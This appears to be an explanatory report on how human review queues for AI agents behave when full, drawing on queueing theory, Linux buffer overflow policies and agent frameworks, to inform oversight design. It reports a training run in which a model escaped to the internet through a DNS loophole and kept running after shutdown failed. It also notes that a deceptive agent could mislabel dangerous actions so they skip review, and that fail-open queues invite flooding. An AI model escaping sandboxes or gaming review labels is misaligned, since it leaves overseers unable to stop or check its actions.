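# What to do when the human review queue for AI agents is full: blocking, dropping, degrading and silent drops

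## What a review queue is and why it fills

A review queue is a list of actions by AI agents, or of records of those actions, waiting for a human decision. Organisations set up these queues to keep some human control over software that can edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money on its own. A queue grows when items join it faster than reviewers can deal with them, which happens easily because agents can act faster than people can read. Items wait in a buffer, which has a limit set either by a person or by the computer's memory.

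When the buffer is full and another item arrives, the system can make the agent wait, which engineers call blocking. It can refuse the item at once and tell the agent so, or discard the item without a review. It can also degrade, which means carrying on with thinner review, with a machine as reviewer, or with agents that have fewer permissions. The overflow policy is the rule that determines which of these happens. Software needed such rules long before AI agents existed, for things like network packets and log messages. Losing a review can do much more harm than losing a log message usually does, because an agent might delete a database with a command nobody checked.

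### A coding agent asks to run a command

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and starts again. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions. The harness can also include a checkpoint where a human must approve a proposed action before the harness carries it out.

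*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. It may read files, edit files in a folder the user has specified, and run local commands. It has to wait for the user's permission to do anything else.

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to repair a failing test. The agent reads the code, changes two files and reruns the test, all inside the sandbox and without asking anyone. The test still fails because a library is missing, and the agent proposes a command to download it. The sandbox has no network access, so the harness holds the command and sends an approval request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a mode in which a second AI agent reviews such requests in place of a human. The reviewer receives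 the exact request and a compact transcript of the work so far, decides whether the command should run, and gives a reason. The command runs if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason and is told to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

Sometimes a review times out without a decision. The harness reports this separately from a denial and informs the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The same distinction is useful when a queue is full, because an overflow reflects only how busy the reviewers are and not a judgement about the command. That command may be a harmless download or the rare request that somebody needed to stop.

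The number of requests that reach a reviewer depends on where the sandbox boundary lies. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. A review team that clears 40 requests an hour would need 18 hours for those 720. When agents send too many mundane requests, OpenAI advises users to fix the boundary first, for instance with a narrow rule that allows one particular test command. A broad rule that allows every command beginning with "python" also shortens the queue, but it removes most of the protection.

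When one person runs a single copy of Codex, that person is the reviewer, and the queue rarely holds more than one request because the agent stops until it gets an answer. A company that runs hundreds of agents may instead pool their requests for a team to review, and that shared queue can overflow.

### Review before action and review after action

The download request is an example of review before action, where the command runs only after a reviewer approves it. In review after action, the agent acts without asking, and the system keeps a record that a reviewer examines later.

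OpenAI also monitors its internal agents in the second way. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system in March 2026. After a session ended, a monitoring model read the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, assigned it a category and severity level within 30 minutes, and sent suspicious cases to people. In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. A team that cleared 40 records an hour would need 250,000 hours to read even ten million, so at this scale a machine has to select the records that enter the human queue.

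By October 2026, review had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (which read signals inside the model), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, and then human response. The stated purpose is to let responders "intervene before incidents escalate". This is a reasonable aim, though more modest than preventing the first harmful step, because an incident may already have begun by the time anyone responds.

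An agent can do a lot between being flagged and being stopped. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes a training run in which a model reached the internet through a loophole in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The delay came from a broken shutdown rather than a full queue, but an agent also keeps running while an alert about it sits unread behind hundreds of others.

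The two kinds of review differ partly because of speed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI expects that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run. Until then, the two kinds behave differently when the queue is full.

When review comes before action and the queue discards the download request, whether the command runs depends on a choice somebody made, perhaps without much thought, when writing the harness. If the harness treats the missing answer as permission, the command runs unreviewed, which engineers call failing open. If it treats the missing answer as a refusal, the command does not run and the agent has to do without the library, which is called failing closed. Two companies could have the same queue, reviewers and number of discarded requests, yet one would have executed every discarded command and the other none. You therefore can't tell much about the danger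 from a count of dropped items unless you know which way the system fails.

When review comes after the action, the library is already installed or the database already deleted, and discarding the record doesn't change that. But reviewers lose the chance to notice the problem, undo the damage while it is still small, and stop the agent before its next step. Review after action therefore always fails open for the action under review, and can fail closed only for later actions, if the system halts an agent whose records nobody is examining.

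OpenAI has built something close to this for its research computers. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's model workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, model output stops too. The designers chose to fail closed, losing working time rather than letting models run where nobody could stop them. The trigger is the loss of the stop mechanism, not a shortage of reviewers, but a company could apply the same rule to a review queue that has been full for an hour.

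### Load factor and waiting time

Review queues fill because agents make work easy to produce, while checking it still takes a person's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, observed that the volume of code from autonomous coding systems quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight. Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that multi-agent systems make possible. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes a hypothetical software team that adopts a coding assistant. In the first quarter, the team finishes more features and closes more tickets. Six months later, the review queues are longer, requests for bug fixes have grown, and senior engineers spend their days reading code that had looked fine. The paper turns this example into a mathematical model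 whose central quantity determines whether a queue can keep up.

The load factor, r, is the number of items that arrive per hour divided by the number that the reviewers can handle per hour. A team that clears 40 items an hour on average has a load factor of 0.8 when 32 items arrive each hour and 1.5 when 60 arrive. Bartolucci and Vivo explain that in a queue with unlimited room, waiting times stabilize if r is below 1 and grow without bound if r is 1 or more.

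Their version of the load factor counts hours of human attention instead of items, which shows how missed errors can overload a team. At 32 items an hour and 1.5 minutes each, reviewers need 48 of the 60 minutes of attention available per hour, so the load factor is 0.8. If one item in twenty contains an error that the reviewer misses, and each error later takes the same team ten minutes to repair, the average item takes 2 minutes. The team then needs 64 minutes of attention per hour, and the load factor is about 1.07. The number of new items has not changed, so a manager who watches only that number will not see why the backlog has started to grow. Capacity also includes only the people allowed to review an item. If only three people in a department of fifty may approve changes to a database, the load factor for those changes depends on how much attention those three have available.

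Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait. In the long run

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the average number that enter per hour, and W is the average time, in hours, that an item spends there. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, so long as the queue is in a steady state. It is handy because two of the three quantities are usually easy to measure. If a review team admits 32 items an hour and on average 4 are waiting or under review, then an item takes 4/32 of an hour, or 7.5 minutes, from arrival to decision.

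The figure of 4 comes from the simplest standard model, which assumes that items arrive at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the team works as one reviewer at the combined speed. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), a textbook, gives the average number of items in the system as r/(1 − r), which is 4 at r = 0.8. At 36 arrivals an hour the average is 9, with a delay of 15 minutes. At 39 arrivals an hour it is 39, with a delay of an hour. Those three extra items an hour quadruple the delay, even though the team can still just keep up. A team that aims to keep every reviewer busy all the time is therefore aiming for a load at which delays rise steeply.

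Uneven review times lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo use a classical formula in which the average wait before a review begins is r/(1 − r) × the mean review time × (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. The exponential model has c² = 1, so at r = 0.8 an item waits 4 × 1.5 minutes = 6 minutes, and the review itself brings the total to the 7.5 minutes above. If most requests take seconds but a few need a long investigation, c² might be 4, and the wait becomes 15 minutes with the same reviewers, arrival rate and mean review time.

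### How much a full queue loses

Real buffers are finite. Let K be the number of items for which the system has room. As Real Statistics' *M/M/1/K Queueing Model* explains, K includes the item under review, so the waiting line proper holds K − 1. An item that arrives when all K places are taken goes away for good. Under the assumptions of the simple model, the share of arriving items that the system loses is

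P = (1 − r)r^K / (1 − r^(K+1))

Let p_n be the share of the time during which exactly n items are in the system. Over a long period, the number of items rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. Rises happen at the rate λp_n and falls at the rate μp_(n+1), where μ (mu) is the number of items the team can clear per hour. These rates are equal, so p_(n+1) = r × p_n. The shares from p_0 to p_K must add up to 1, so p_0 is (1 − r)/(1 − r^(K+1)). Multiplying p_0 by r^K gives p_K, the share of the time during which the system is full. At r = 1 this formula becomes 0/0, and the correct value is 1/(K + 1). p_K is also the share of random arrivals that find the system full. Deng (2015) therefore notes in *TELE302 Lecture 8* that only (1 − p_K)λ items an hour actually enter, and Little's law must use this reduced rate.

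The two formulas give these results for the team that clears 40 items an hour. The last column includes the review itself and covers only the items that get in.

| Arrivals per hour | Load factor | Room for | Share lost | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.3% | 6 minutes |
| 32 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.23% | 7 minutes |
| 40 | 1.0 | 20 | 4.8% | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 1.5 | 20 | 33.3% | 27 minutes |
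| 60 | 1.5 | 2,000 | 33.3% | 50 hours |

At 32 arrivals an hour, a larger buffer is well worth the added delay. Ten more places cut losses to a tenth, from about six items in an eight-hour day to fewer than one, and raise the average delay by little more than a minute. Some items are still lost, even though the team in the top row is idle for twelve minutes in every hour, because items arrive in clumps and a clump is occasionally larger than the free space. A manager who sees that idle time could easily assume that nothing is lost.

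At 60 arrivals an hour, the size of the buffer makes no difference to the losses. Sixty items arrive each hour and at most forty are reviewed, so twenty have to go elsewhere. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* uses the same counting to show that, for a queue that never empties, the share lost is arrivals minus capacity, divided by arrivals. Here that is 20/60, or a third. The rule also holds for several reviewers working side by side.

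The loss formula rests on assumptions that agents will often break. Fifty agents that all start at nine in the morning do not produce random arrivals, and a small buffer will lose more of their requests than the formula predicts. Agents that resubmit refused requests raise the arrival rate, while agents that wait for an answer lower it because they send nothing new in the meantime. The formula therefore describes queues that refuse or discard items much better than queues that make agents wait. The 2.3% loss in the top row is only a rough guide. The one-third loss in the bottom rows is far more reliable, because as long as 60 items an hour keep coming and the team clears 40, no pattern of arrivals or review times can reduce it.

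Under overload, the larger buffer makes items wait longer without increasing the number the team reviews. The team clears 40 items an hour, so an item that gets into a nearly full queue waits about half an hour if the buffer holds 20 items and about 50 hours if it holds 2,000. With the larger buffer, the programmer's download request in review before action would come back after more than two days of round-the-clock reviewing. In review after action, a reviewer would open the record of a breach about 50 hours after it happened, whereas OpenAI's monitoring took 15 minutes to flag one.

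A buffer helps when an overload is temporary. Suppose a team can review 40 items an hour and normally receives 32, but 60 arrive in one unusual hour. The backlog grows by about 20, and the team then clears it in two and a half hours with its 8 spare reviews an hour. A buffer with room for 10 items would lose more than half of the extra items, while one with room for 40 would usually lose none.

If items keep arriving at 60 an hour, a queue with room for 2,000 takes about 100 hours to fill. Nothing is lost during that time, so enlarging the buffer will seem to have solved the problem. Once the queue is full, the system loses a third of all arrivals, and the items that do get in face a long delay.

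A busy spell counts as a burst only if enough slack follows it to clear the backlog. Suppose agents send 32 requests an hour around the clock to a team that can review 40 an hour and works eight hours a day. The load factor is 0.8 during office hours but 2.4 over the whole day, because 768 requests arrive and the team can review only 320. Each night adds 512 requests to the queue, and the next day's slack clears 64 of them. The backlog therefore grows by 448 requests a day, so a buffer of any size eventually fills. The team needs fewer requests, faster reviews or a night shift.

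## How existing software handles a full buffer

Operating system developers document their overflow policies in manuals. Linux alone has buffers that make programs wait, some that return an error, some that discard items, and one that can halt the whole machine. Most hold records of past events, as in review after action. Two hold requests that another program must answer before they can proceed, so they are the most similar to an approval queue for agents.

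### Linux auditing

Linux can record security events, such as a program opening a protected file. An administrator writes rules that select which events to record. The kernel, the core of the operating system, puts a record of each selected event in a buffer, and a background program called auditd takes the records out and stores them. The producer is the program that triggered the rule.

The manual page *auditctl(8)* describes the settings that apply when auditd falls behind. An event passes through these steps:

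1. A program asks the kernel to do something that matches a rule. The kernel does it, and tries to write a record as the request ends.
2. If the buffer has room, the record goes in and the program carries on. The setting backlog_limit fixes the room, and the kernel's default is 64 records.
3. If the buffer is full, the program waits for room, for at most the time in backlog_wait_time. The default is 60 seconds.
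4. If there is still no room, the kernel gives up on the record and acts on the failure flag, which can be 0, 1 or 2.

If the flag is 0, the kernel skips the record and continues silently. If it is 1, the default, the kernel prints a message to the system log. If it is 2, the kernel halts the machine (a kernel panic). According to *auditctl(8)*, administrators of secure environments will probably want 2, and some official security rules also call for a halt.

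An older copy of *audit_set_failure(3)*, the manual page for programmers, lists 0 as the log message and 1 as silence, the reverse of the current version and *auditctl(8)*. Anyone who followed the older copy and chose 0 on a current system would expect a message about each overflow and get none.

An administrator can also see from the log message how many records were lost, but not what was in them. A support page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reproduces the messages that customers see. They contain only a warning, the size of the buffer and a running total of lost records, which is 44,393 in the example. *audit_set_failure(3)*, by contrast, describes value 1 as printing the audit record itself, which suggests that the record survives in the system log. The AWS page also shows that Linux holds back some repeated messages to keep the log readable, and prints lines such as "153 callbacks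 suppressed" in their place.

AWS advises customers to enlarge the buffer from the default 320 records, which take 2.7 MiB of memory, to 8,192 records, which take 70 MiB. The extra room helps during a burst but not during a lasting overload, and the same is true of a review queue.

Linux auditing creates its record at the end of the request, so waiting or halting cannot prevent the action that triggered the rule. It can only stop the program, or the whole machine, from taking further actions without a record. A company could do the same for agents by letting each action run but holding the next one until the record of the first is in the queue.

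### A machine that seemed to hang, and machines that stopped

Waiting for buffer space can nearly stop a machine. In June 2005 Debora Velarde reported to the Linux audit mailing list that a system had hung while repeatedly printing that its buffer held 258 records, over a limit of 256, and that 58 records had been lost. Woodhouse (2005), in *audit_backlog_limit messages*, replied that the machine was "just going slowly", not hung, because every action that needed a record waited a minute for space. A program that opens thirty audited files would then take half an hour instead of a fraction of a second, and a user couldn't tell the delay from a crash.

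Woodhouse suspected from other reports that auditd was itself subject to auditing. In that case auditd, which empties the buffer, can also produce records that have to go into it, and may end up waiting for space that only it can free. A review system for agents could deadlock in the same way if, for example, the AI model that summarizes requests for the reviewers needs approval from the same queue before it can open a file.

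Woodhouse planned to make the system stop waiting after the first failure, so that later records would fail immediately. The machine would respond again but lose records faster. This is a sensible fix for a computer that people are trying to use, but it means the system would block at the start of an overload and discard records for the rest of it. A test with a short overload would show only the blocking.

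Halting is the harsher option, and Red Hat, a business Linux vendor, has documented several cases. Red Hat's *System crashed with the message "Kernel panic"* describes a machine that stopped on 9 April 2012 after running for a day and eight hours. Its buffer was limited to 16,384 records, and the machine halted after losing one record, the 16,385th. The program running at the time was `find`, an ordinary file-search tool.

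Red Hat's *System panics with "Kernel panic"* covers versions 5 to 9 of the company's Linux and includes two crashes. In one, the buffer had exceeded its limit of 8,192 and 57 records had been lost. The system was running "chown", which changes the owner of a file, and the trace shows the kernel trying to write a record at the end of a request. The kernel had therefore already carried out the request when the machine crashed.

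The other crash came from a different buffer, the kernel's retry queue for records it has not managed to hand to auditd. When that queue overflowed, the machine halted too. An administrator who had raised only backlog_limit might have thought the problem was solved. Agent systems also tend to have several buffers in a row, perhaps one in the harness, one in a message service and one on the reviewers' screens, and each needs an overflow policy.

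Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, pointed out that the failure flag governs only the kernel, while auditd has separate settings for its own errors. A machine that halts when the kernel's buffer overflows may therefore keep running when auditd fails to store what it has received.

Kernel developers regard the halt as correct behaviour. In 2020 an automated tester, which feeds the kernel unusual inputs to find bugs, set the flag to 2 and then reported the resulting crash. In the discussion collected under Moore (2020), *kernel panic*, Eric Paris said this looked like the system working as designed, and Moore agreed. But Dmitry Vyukov, who spoke for the testing project, thought the only option for now was to stop testing the audit code, even though the tests had found about five real bugs in it. A strict overflow policy can have this side effect in other settings too, because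 people will look for ways to exempt their work from review if a full queue keeps stopping useful work.

### An error that some senders never see

Programs that send data over a network use more than one buffer, and Linux treats them differently. The manual page *send(2)* describes the function that a program calls to send a message. If the message doesn't fit into the buffer of the program's own connection, the program normally waits, which this report calls blocking. A programmer can turn waiting off, and the function then refuses the message with an error that effectively means "try again later".

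The network device has its own output queue further along. *send(2)* lists the error ENOBUFS, "no buffer space", for when this queue is full, so the sender would know that the system had not taken the message. But according to a note in the entry, this does not normally happen in Linux, where "packets are just silently dropped when a device queue overflows".

In *udp sendmsg ENOBUFS clarification*, Hunt (2019) describes running a benchmark that sends packets by UDP, a simple protocol without built-in confirmation of delivery. The benchmark reported sending data faster than the network link could carry it. The device queue was overflowing, and the kernel discarded the excess packets but reported success, so the benchmark counted them as sent.

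The code that Hunt quotes clarifies the remark in *send(2)*. When the queue rejects a UDP packet, the kernel generates an ENOBUFS error, which the program receives only if it has enabled the IP_RECVERR option. Otherwise, the kernel adds one to a system-wide count of send errors and reports success to the program. The drop is silent for the sender by default, but an administrator who knows which counter to read can find it.

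Willem de Bruijn, another kernel developer, replied that he had thought the option only added detail to errors that programs received anyway. He did not know why the kernel behaved this way, and the behaviour was older than the project's version history. Neither developer had meant to hide losses, but the manual didn't explain the behaviour, and a test program reported an impossible speed. An agent harness that returns "submitted" as soon as it hands over a request, whatever happens to the request afterwards, would mislead an agent in the same way.

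Even an accurate "success" may mean only that the packet was queued. De Bruijn noted that the function may return once a packet is in the queue, so the sender is not told if the packet is dropped later. *send(2)* also warns that the function does not indicate a failure to deliver.

### The same error for a receiver

ENOBUFS has a different meaning in netlink, the channel through which the Linux kernel notifies programs of changes such as a new network address. There, the receiving program gets the error. According to *netlink(7)*, the kernel drops a message if the receiver's buffer is full, and the kernel and the program then "no longer have the same view of kernel state". The program gets ENOBUFS the next time it tries to read and must then resynchronize, usually by requesting a complete list of the current state.

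A complete list updates the program's record of the current state but doesn't recover what happened during the gap. For example, an address that was added and then removed in that time won't be in the list. Similarly, a reviewer who has missed an hour of an agent's records can see the current state of the files, but not whether the agent copied a password during that hour.

An overflow is worse than the manual suggests. In a discussion of Aring's (2021) proposed correction to *netlink.7*, Pablo Neira Ayuso, who works on Linux's packet-filtering software, explained that once a receiver's buffer for broadcast messages overflows, the kernel drops every further message until the receiver has emptied it completely. He warned that the very large buffers some people choose in response to ENOBUFS may make things worse, because they take longer to empty.

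Suppose 1,200 messages arrive each second and the program can read 1,000. A buffer for 500 messages fills in 2.5 seconds, and then the kernel drops every new message for half a second while the program empties it. A buffer for 10,000 messages fills in 50 seconds and takes 10 seconds to empty. Both lose one message in six, as the counting rule for overloaded queues predicts. But the small buffer leaves many half-second gaps, while the large one leaves fewer gaps of ten seconds each, which are probably worse for someone trying to reconstruct an incident.

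Netlink also has an option that turns the error off. The manual described it as a way to "avoid receiving ENOBUFS errors", and Aring wanted to add that it does not make netlink more reliable, since a reader might take the old wording to mean that the kernel would prevent the losses. The option also turns off the rule that drops everything until the buffer is empty, which suits a program that can tolerate a few missing messages and does not plan to resynchronize. Such a program loses fewer messages each time the buffer fills, but it gets no notice of the loss.

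Software can guarantee complete records, but only by giving up something else. Linux firewalls keep a table of open connections, and a combination of netlink options guarantees that a logging program hears about every connection that closes. The kernel does this by keeping each closed connection until the notice is delivered. Florian Westphal, another developer in the discussion, objected that if the logging program gets stuck, the table eventually fills and the firewall stops accepting new connections. He did not think it was good general practice. Neira Ayuso replied that it made sense for a few users, such as those who need a complete connection log, and that they accept dropped traffic in exchange.

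### Markers for missing events

Linux's inotify and fanotify systems notify programs such as backup tools and virus scanners when files change. Each has a limited queue and discards events beyond the limit, but adds a special entry to the queue to mark the overflow. According to the manual pages *inotify(7)* and *fanotify(7)*, the system always generates this entry.

The marker is useful and adds little overhead. It sits in the same stream as the events, so any program that reads them will see it without checking a separate counter. It shows that events are missing, but not which ones or how many. *inotify(7)* therefore suggests that a program may have to rebuild its stored picture of the files from scratch, which can take a lot of work. Counting the events doesn't help, because inotify merges identical events that the program has not yet read.

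Programs must still act on the marker, and some don't. In 2016, eleven years after inotify entered Linux, Zeldovich's *Properly handle inotify's IN_Q_OVERFLOW event* changed a widely used library to pass the marker to applications as an error. The developers of Tahoe-LAFS, a file-storage system, opened a ticket about the same problem in a feature that uploads changed files. In *Magic Folder on Linux*, davidsarah noted that the program could in principle detect the marker and rescan the folder, but the developers closed the ticket as "wontfix". The example program in *fanotify(7)* contains the comment "Here, we simply ignore queue overflow". A marker in an agent review queue would need someone assigned to read it and a rule for what that person does next.

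### Queues that hold decisions

Besides reporting, fanotify can hold a program back until another program gives permission, which makes it a working example of review before action. Suppose a virus scanner is set up to approve every file before another program opens it. When a text editor tries to open a file, the kernel puts a permission request in the scanner's queue and makes the editor wait. The scanner reads the request, examines the file and writes back "allow" or "deny". If the answer is "deny", the editor gets an error. The download request from the beginning of the report works the same way, with an agent in place of the editor and a human reviewer in place of the scanner.

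If the scanner reads the request but never answers, the editor waits indefinitely. In *INFO*, Honza dealt with a task that had been stuck for more than 140 seconds because an automated test had created such requests and failed to answer them. He called the wait correct behaviour, because whoever asks to approve file openings is responsible for replying. Szeredi (2025) later added a warning, off by default, for requests that go unanswered too long, because customers' machines had been locking up when handling one request set off another, a problem similar to auditd's in 2005.

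If the scanner closes its connection to fanotify, perhaps because it has crashed, the kernel fails open by approving every request that is still waiting. It does this to avoid a deadlock, which has little to do with security. Paris explained in *fanotify* that a program waiting for an answer held a lock the scanner needed to shut down, so each could wait for the other forever. Approving all the requests released the lock, though refusing them would presumably have released it too.

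A request may also fail to enter the queue, and the outcome then depends on the reason. In the kernel's source file, */linux/fs/notify/fanotify/fanotify.c*, the kernel denies access if it can't find memory for the request, so no event is lost, according to a comment in the code. If the queue doesn't accept the request, the code deletes it and returns zero, which means "allowed". A full queue probably takes this second path, so the file opens without a check. Android's copy of the kernel contains the same two branches.

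A security team that knew only about the memory case would believe that fanotify fails closed. The manual page does not specify what happens to a permission request when the queue is full. For an agent harness, someone should document the result of every path where a request can end without an answer, and test each one by filling the queue or stopping the review program.

NFQUEUE, part of the Linux packet filter, holds network packets while a program, often one that looks for attacks, decides whether to accept or drop each one. When the queue is full, the kernel fails closed by default, dropping new packets. An administrator can set a fail-open option so that the kernel accepts them without inspection instead. The kernel also drops packets when no inspecting program is running, unless the administrator sets a separate option, queue-bypass.

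The fail-open option makes sense for a company that would rather lose some protection than lose its network connection. It also gives an attacker a reason to fill the queue, because packets that arrive while it is full pass through uninspected. The default of dropping packets does less harm than it might seem, since many network protocols resend them. Not every agent action is retried this way, but a harness can at least keep the refused command and let the agent ask again later.

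### Logging libraries and Windows

Logging libraries record what a program is doing. Each line has a severity level, from "trace" and "debug" through "info" to "warn" and "error". Logback, a common Java library, can put lines in a buffer so that the application doesn't have to wait for the disk. The buffer holds 256 lines by default. When less than a fifth of it is free, Logback starts discarding trace, debug and info lines to save space for warnings and errors. If the buffer still fills, the application waits. Log4j, another Java library, makes the application wait by default but can be set to discard lines by severity instead.

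Discarding the least severe log lines before the buffer is full is better than discarding whatever arrives last, because few people will miss those lines. But this policy depends on accurate severity labels. The programmer who writes a log line also chooses its severity, usually long before any overload and with no reason to misstate it. If an agent labelled its own actions, a mistaken or deceptive agent could mark the deletion of a database as routine, and the system would discard that item first. The label should therefore come from somewhere the agent can't influence, such as a fixed list of commands.

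The Windows setting CrashOnAuditFail is the counterpart to Linux's failure flag. When it is on and Windows cannot write an event to its security log, the machine stops. This usually happens because the log has reached its maximum size and an administrator has configured Windows not to overwrite it. The setting is off by default, and the security log normally replaces its oldest entries with new ones, whereas Linux auditing discards the newest record.

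After such a stop, Windows changes the setting from 1 to 2, and only administrators can log on until one of them deals with the full log and resets the setting. A system that halts agents when the review queue is full could likewise require a person to look at the backlog before the agents start again.

### The systems compared

The table shows what each system does in its default state, unless the row names an option.

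| System | Who waits | What goes missing | Who finds out | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux auditing | The program that caused the event, up to 60 seconds | The record | Readers of the system log | Flag 1, a log message; room for 64 records |
| Sending, connection buffer full | The sender | Nothing | The sender, if it has turned waiting off | Wait |
| Sending by UDP, device queue full | Nobody | The packet | Readers of a system counter | The sender sees success |
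| Netlink broadcasts | Nobody | Every message until the buffer is empty | The receiver, through ENOBUFS | Error on |
| Inotify | Nobody | Events beyond the limit | The receiver, through a marker | Marker on |
| Fanotify permission requests | The program opening the file, without limit | The check, if the request doesn't get into the queue | The receiver, if it reads the marker | The file apparently opens |
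| NFQUEUE | The packet, until the verdict | The packet | Readers of a kernel counter | Drop; fail-open is an option |
| Logback with a buffer | The application, once the buffer is full | Trace, debug and info lines | Nobody | Discarding starts at 80% full |
| Windows security log | Nobody | The oldest entries | Nobody | Overwrite; CrashOnAuditFail is off |

Most of the defaults keep the machine running and accept some loss, which is reasonable for what these systems do. Losing a log line doesn't change the event it recorded. When Linux loses the record of a chown command, the file still has its new owner, and the harm is that an investigator may not find out. A lost approval request is different because the command has not run yet, and the harness must still either run it or refuse it. In the table, only fanotify permission requests and NFQUEUE resemble this, and they appear to have opposite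 defaults.

A program that has lost netlink messages can resynchronize by requesting the current state, but there is no equivalent state to request when a reviewer never saw a command. If the command has already run, review comes too late to prevent it, and if it hasn't, someone must submit it again.

The waiting times don't suit human reviewers. Linux lets a program wait 60 seconds because auditd can normally clear many records in that time, and the program is waiting only for room in the buffer. An agent that needs review before acting must wait for room and then for a decision. If the team that clears 40 items an hour has a full queue of 20, a place opens every 90 seconds on average. Under the simple model, an agent that gives up after 60 seconds will fail to get in about half the time, even with no other agent competing. If it gets in, it waits another half hour.

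## Making agents wait, or turning them away

A harness that checks actions before they run usually does so by blocking. The agent stops at the action that needs approval and goes on when it has an answer. People may take hours to answer, so the harness has to save the agent's work and restore it later. LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, has a function called "interrupt" for this purpose. The documentation from LangChain, the company that develops the framework, describes roughly these steps:

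1. The agent reaches an action that needs approval, and its code calls the function with a description of the action.
2. The framework stops the agent and saves its state, preferably in a database, under an identifier called a thread ID.
3. The framework passes the description to the program that shows requests to reviewers.
4. The agent waits, with no time limit.
5. A reviewer decides, and the program restarts the agent with the decision and the same thread ID.
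6. The framework loads the saved state, and the agent carries out the action or drops it.

A saved agent needs almost no computing power, so the main drawback of a long wait is the delay. But the pause can fail in LangGraph, which stops the agent by raising an exception, the way programs normally signal errors. If a programmer has put the call that pauses the agent inside code that catches every error, that code also catches the exception and the agent doesn't stop. The agent might then go on to take the action that needed approval, depending on how the code handles errors.

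### Why a queue of waiting agents stays short

Suppose 20 agents each need an approval after every 10 minutes of work, and a review team can clear 40 requests an hour. If the agents never had to wait, they would send 120 requests an hour, three times what the team can handle. But agents send no new requests while they wait. Once the reviewers are constantly busy, they make 40 decisions an hour for 20 agents, so each agent gets one every 30 minutes. It works for 10 minutes and waits for 20, including the time the review takes.

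The queue then holds an average of 40 × 1/3, or about 13 requests, by Little's law. It can never hold more than 20, because no agent has more than one request in it, so a buffer with 20 places never overflows. If the same agents sent their requests and kept working instead of waiting, the queue would grow by 80 an hour and reach 640 by the end of an eight-hour day.

Blocking limits the queue by slowing the agents down. With 40 agents, each agent's cycle takes an hour, including 50 minutes of waiting, and the team still approves at most 40 actions an hour. The reviewers reach their limit at about eight agents, since a cycle with no queue takes 11.5 minutes and the team needs 1.5 minutes per request. Agents beyond that number add waiting time but hardly any finished work.

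The usual measurements can miss this, so it is better to monitor waiting time. The reviewers receive 40 requests an hour and clear 40, so the load factor is 1 whether the company runs 20 agents or 200. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for companies that run agents, recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue. That would catch a queue that keeps growing, but the queue in this example levels off at 13 while the average agent is idle two thirds of the time.

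Users notice when an agent has to wait for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval of every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but acknowledges that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers turn the checks off.

### When agents multiply or carry on working

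The limit of 20 holds only if the number of agents is fixed and each agent has one request outstanding. Both conditions are easy to break. LangGraph lets an agent split its work into parallel branches, and each branch can pause for its own approval. Twenty agents with five branches each can have 100 requests in the queue.

When several requests are open at once, an answer can also get attached to the wrong question. LangGraph gives pauses in parallel branches separate identifiers, but when a single step contains several questions, it matches answers to them by order. If the order changes between the pause and the restart, an approval meant for one action can go to another.

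Agents that start other agents are a bigger problem. A scheduler might keep 20 agents working at all times by starting a new one whenever an existing one stops to wait. The working agents then send 120 requests an hour, as if none had waited, and the queue again grows by 80 an hour. Each agent is blocked correctly, so testing one agent would not reveal the problem.

When one agent delegates a task to another, Claude Code checks that the task fits what the user wanted before the second agent begins, and examines that agent's whole history when it returns (InfoQ, 2026). These checks are meant to catch bad tasks and manipulated agents, so a hundred sensible tasks would presumably pass and could then produce a hundred approval requests. To keep the queue short, the harness would also have to count open requests across an agent and everything it has started, and refuse to start another agent when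 the total is too high.

### What can break during the wait

An agent may stop halfway through a change. For example, it might rename a column in a customer database and then ask for permission to update the website that reads the column. Until a reviewer answers, the website fails because it still looks for the old name. If the agent asked on a Friday evening, customers may see errors until Monday. CloudWeGo's *Interrupt/Resume (human-in-the-loop)*, a tutorial for another agent framework, teaches developers to pause at a "safe boundary". In this example, the agent should pause before renaming the column and ask for approval of both changes together.

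An agent that holds a lock while it waits for approval can delay other agents. Programs often lock a database record while changing it so that no other program can interfere. If the agent keeps that lock during review, any other agent that needs the record must wait too, even if its own work needs no review. In the worst case, the reviewer's screen needs the locked record to display the request, so neither the agent nor the reviewer can continue. An agent should therefore release its locks before it waits, and check the record again afterwards.

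The restart can also cause damage. LangGraph runs the whole step again from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where the agent stopped, so any code before the pause runs twice. If a step creates a refund and then asks whether to send it, the restart creates a second refund, even if the reviewer says no, because a rejection also restarts the step. LangChain advises developers to put such operations after the pause, or to write them so that repeating them changes nothing.

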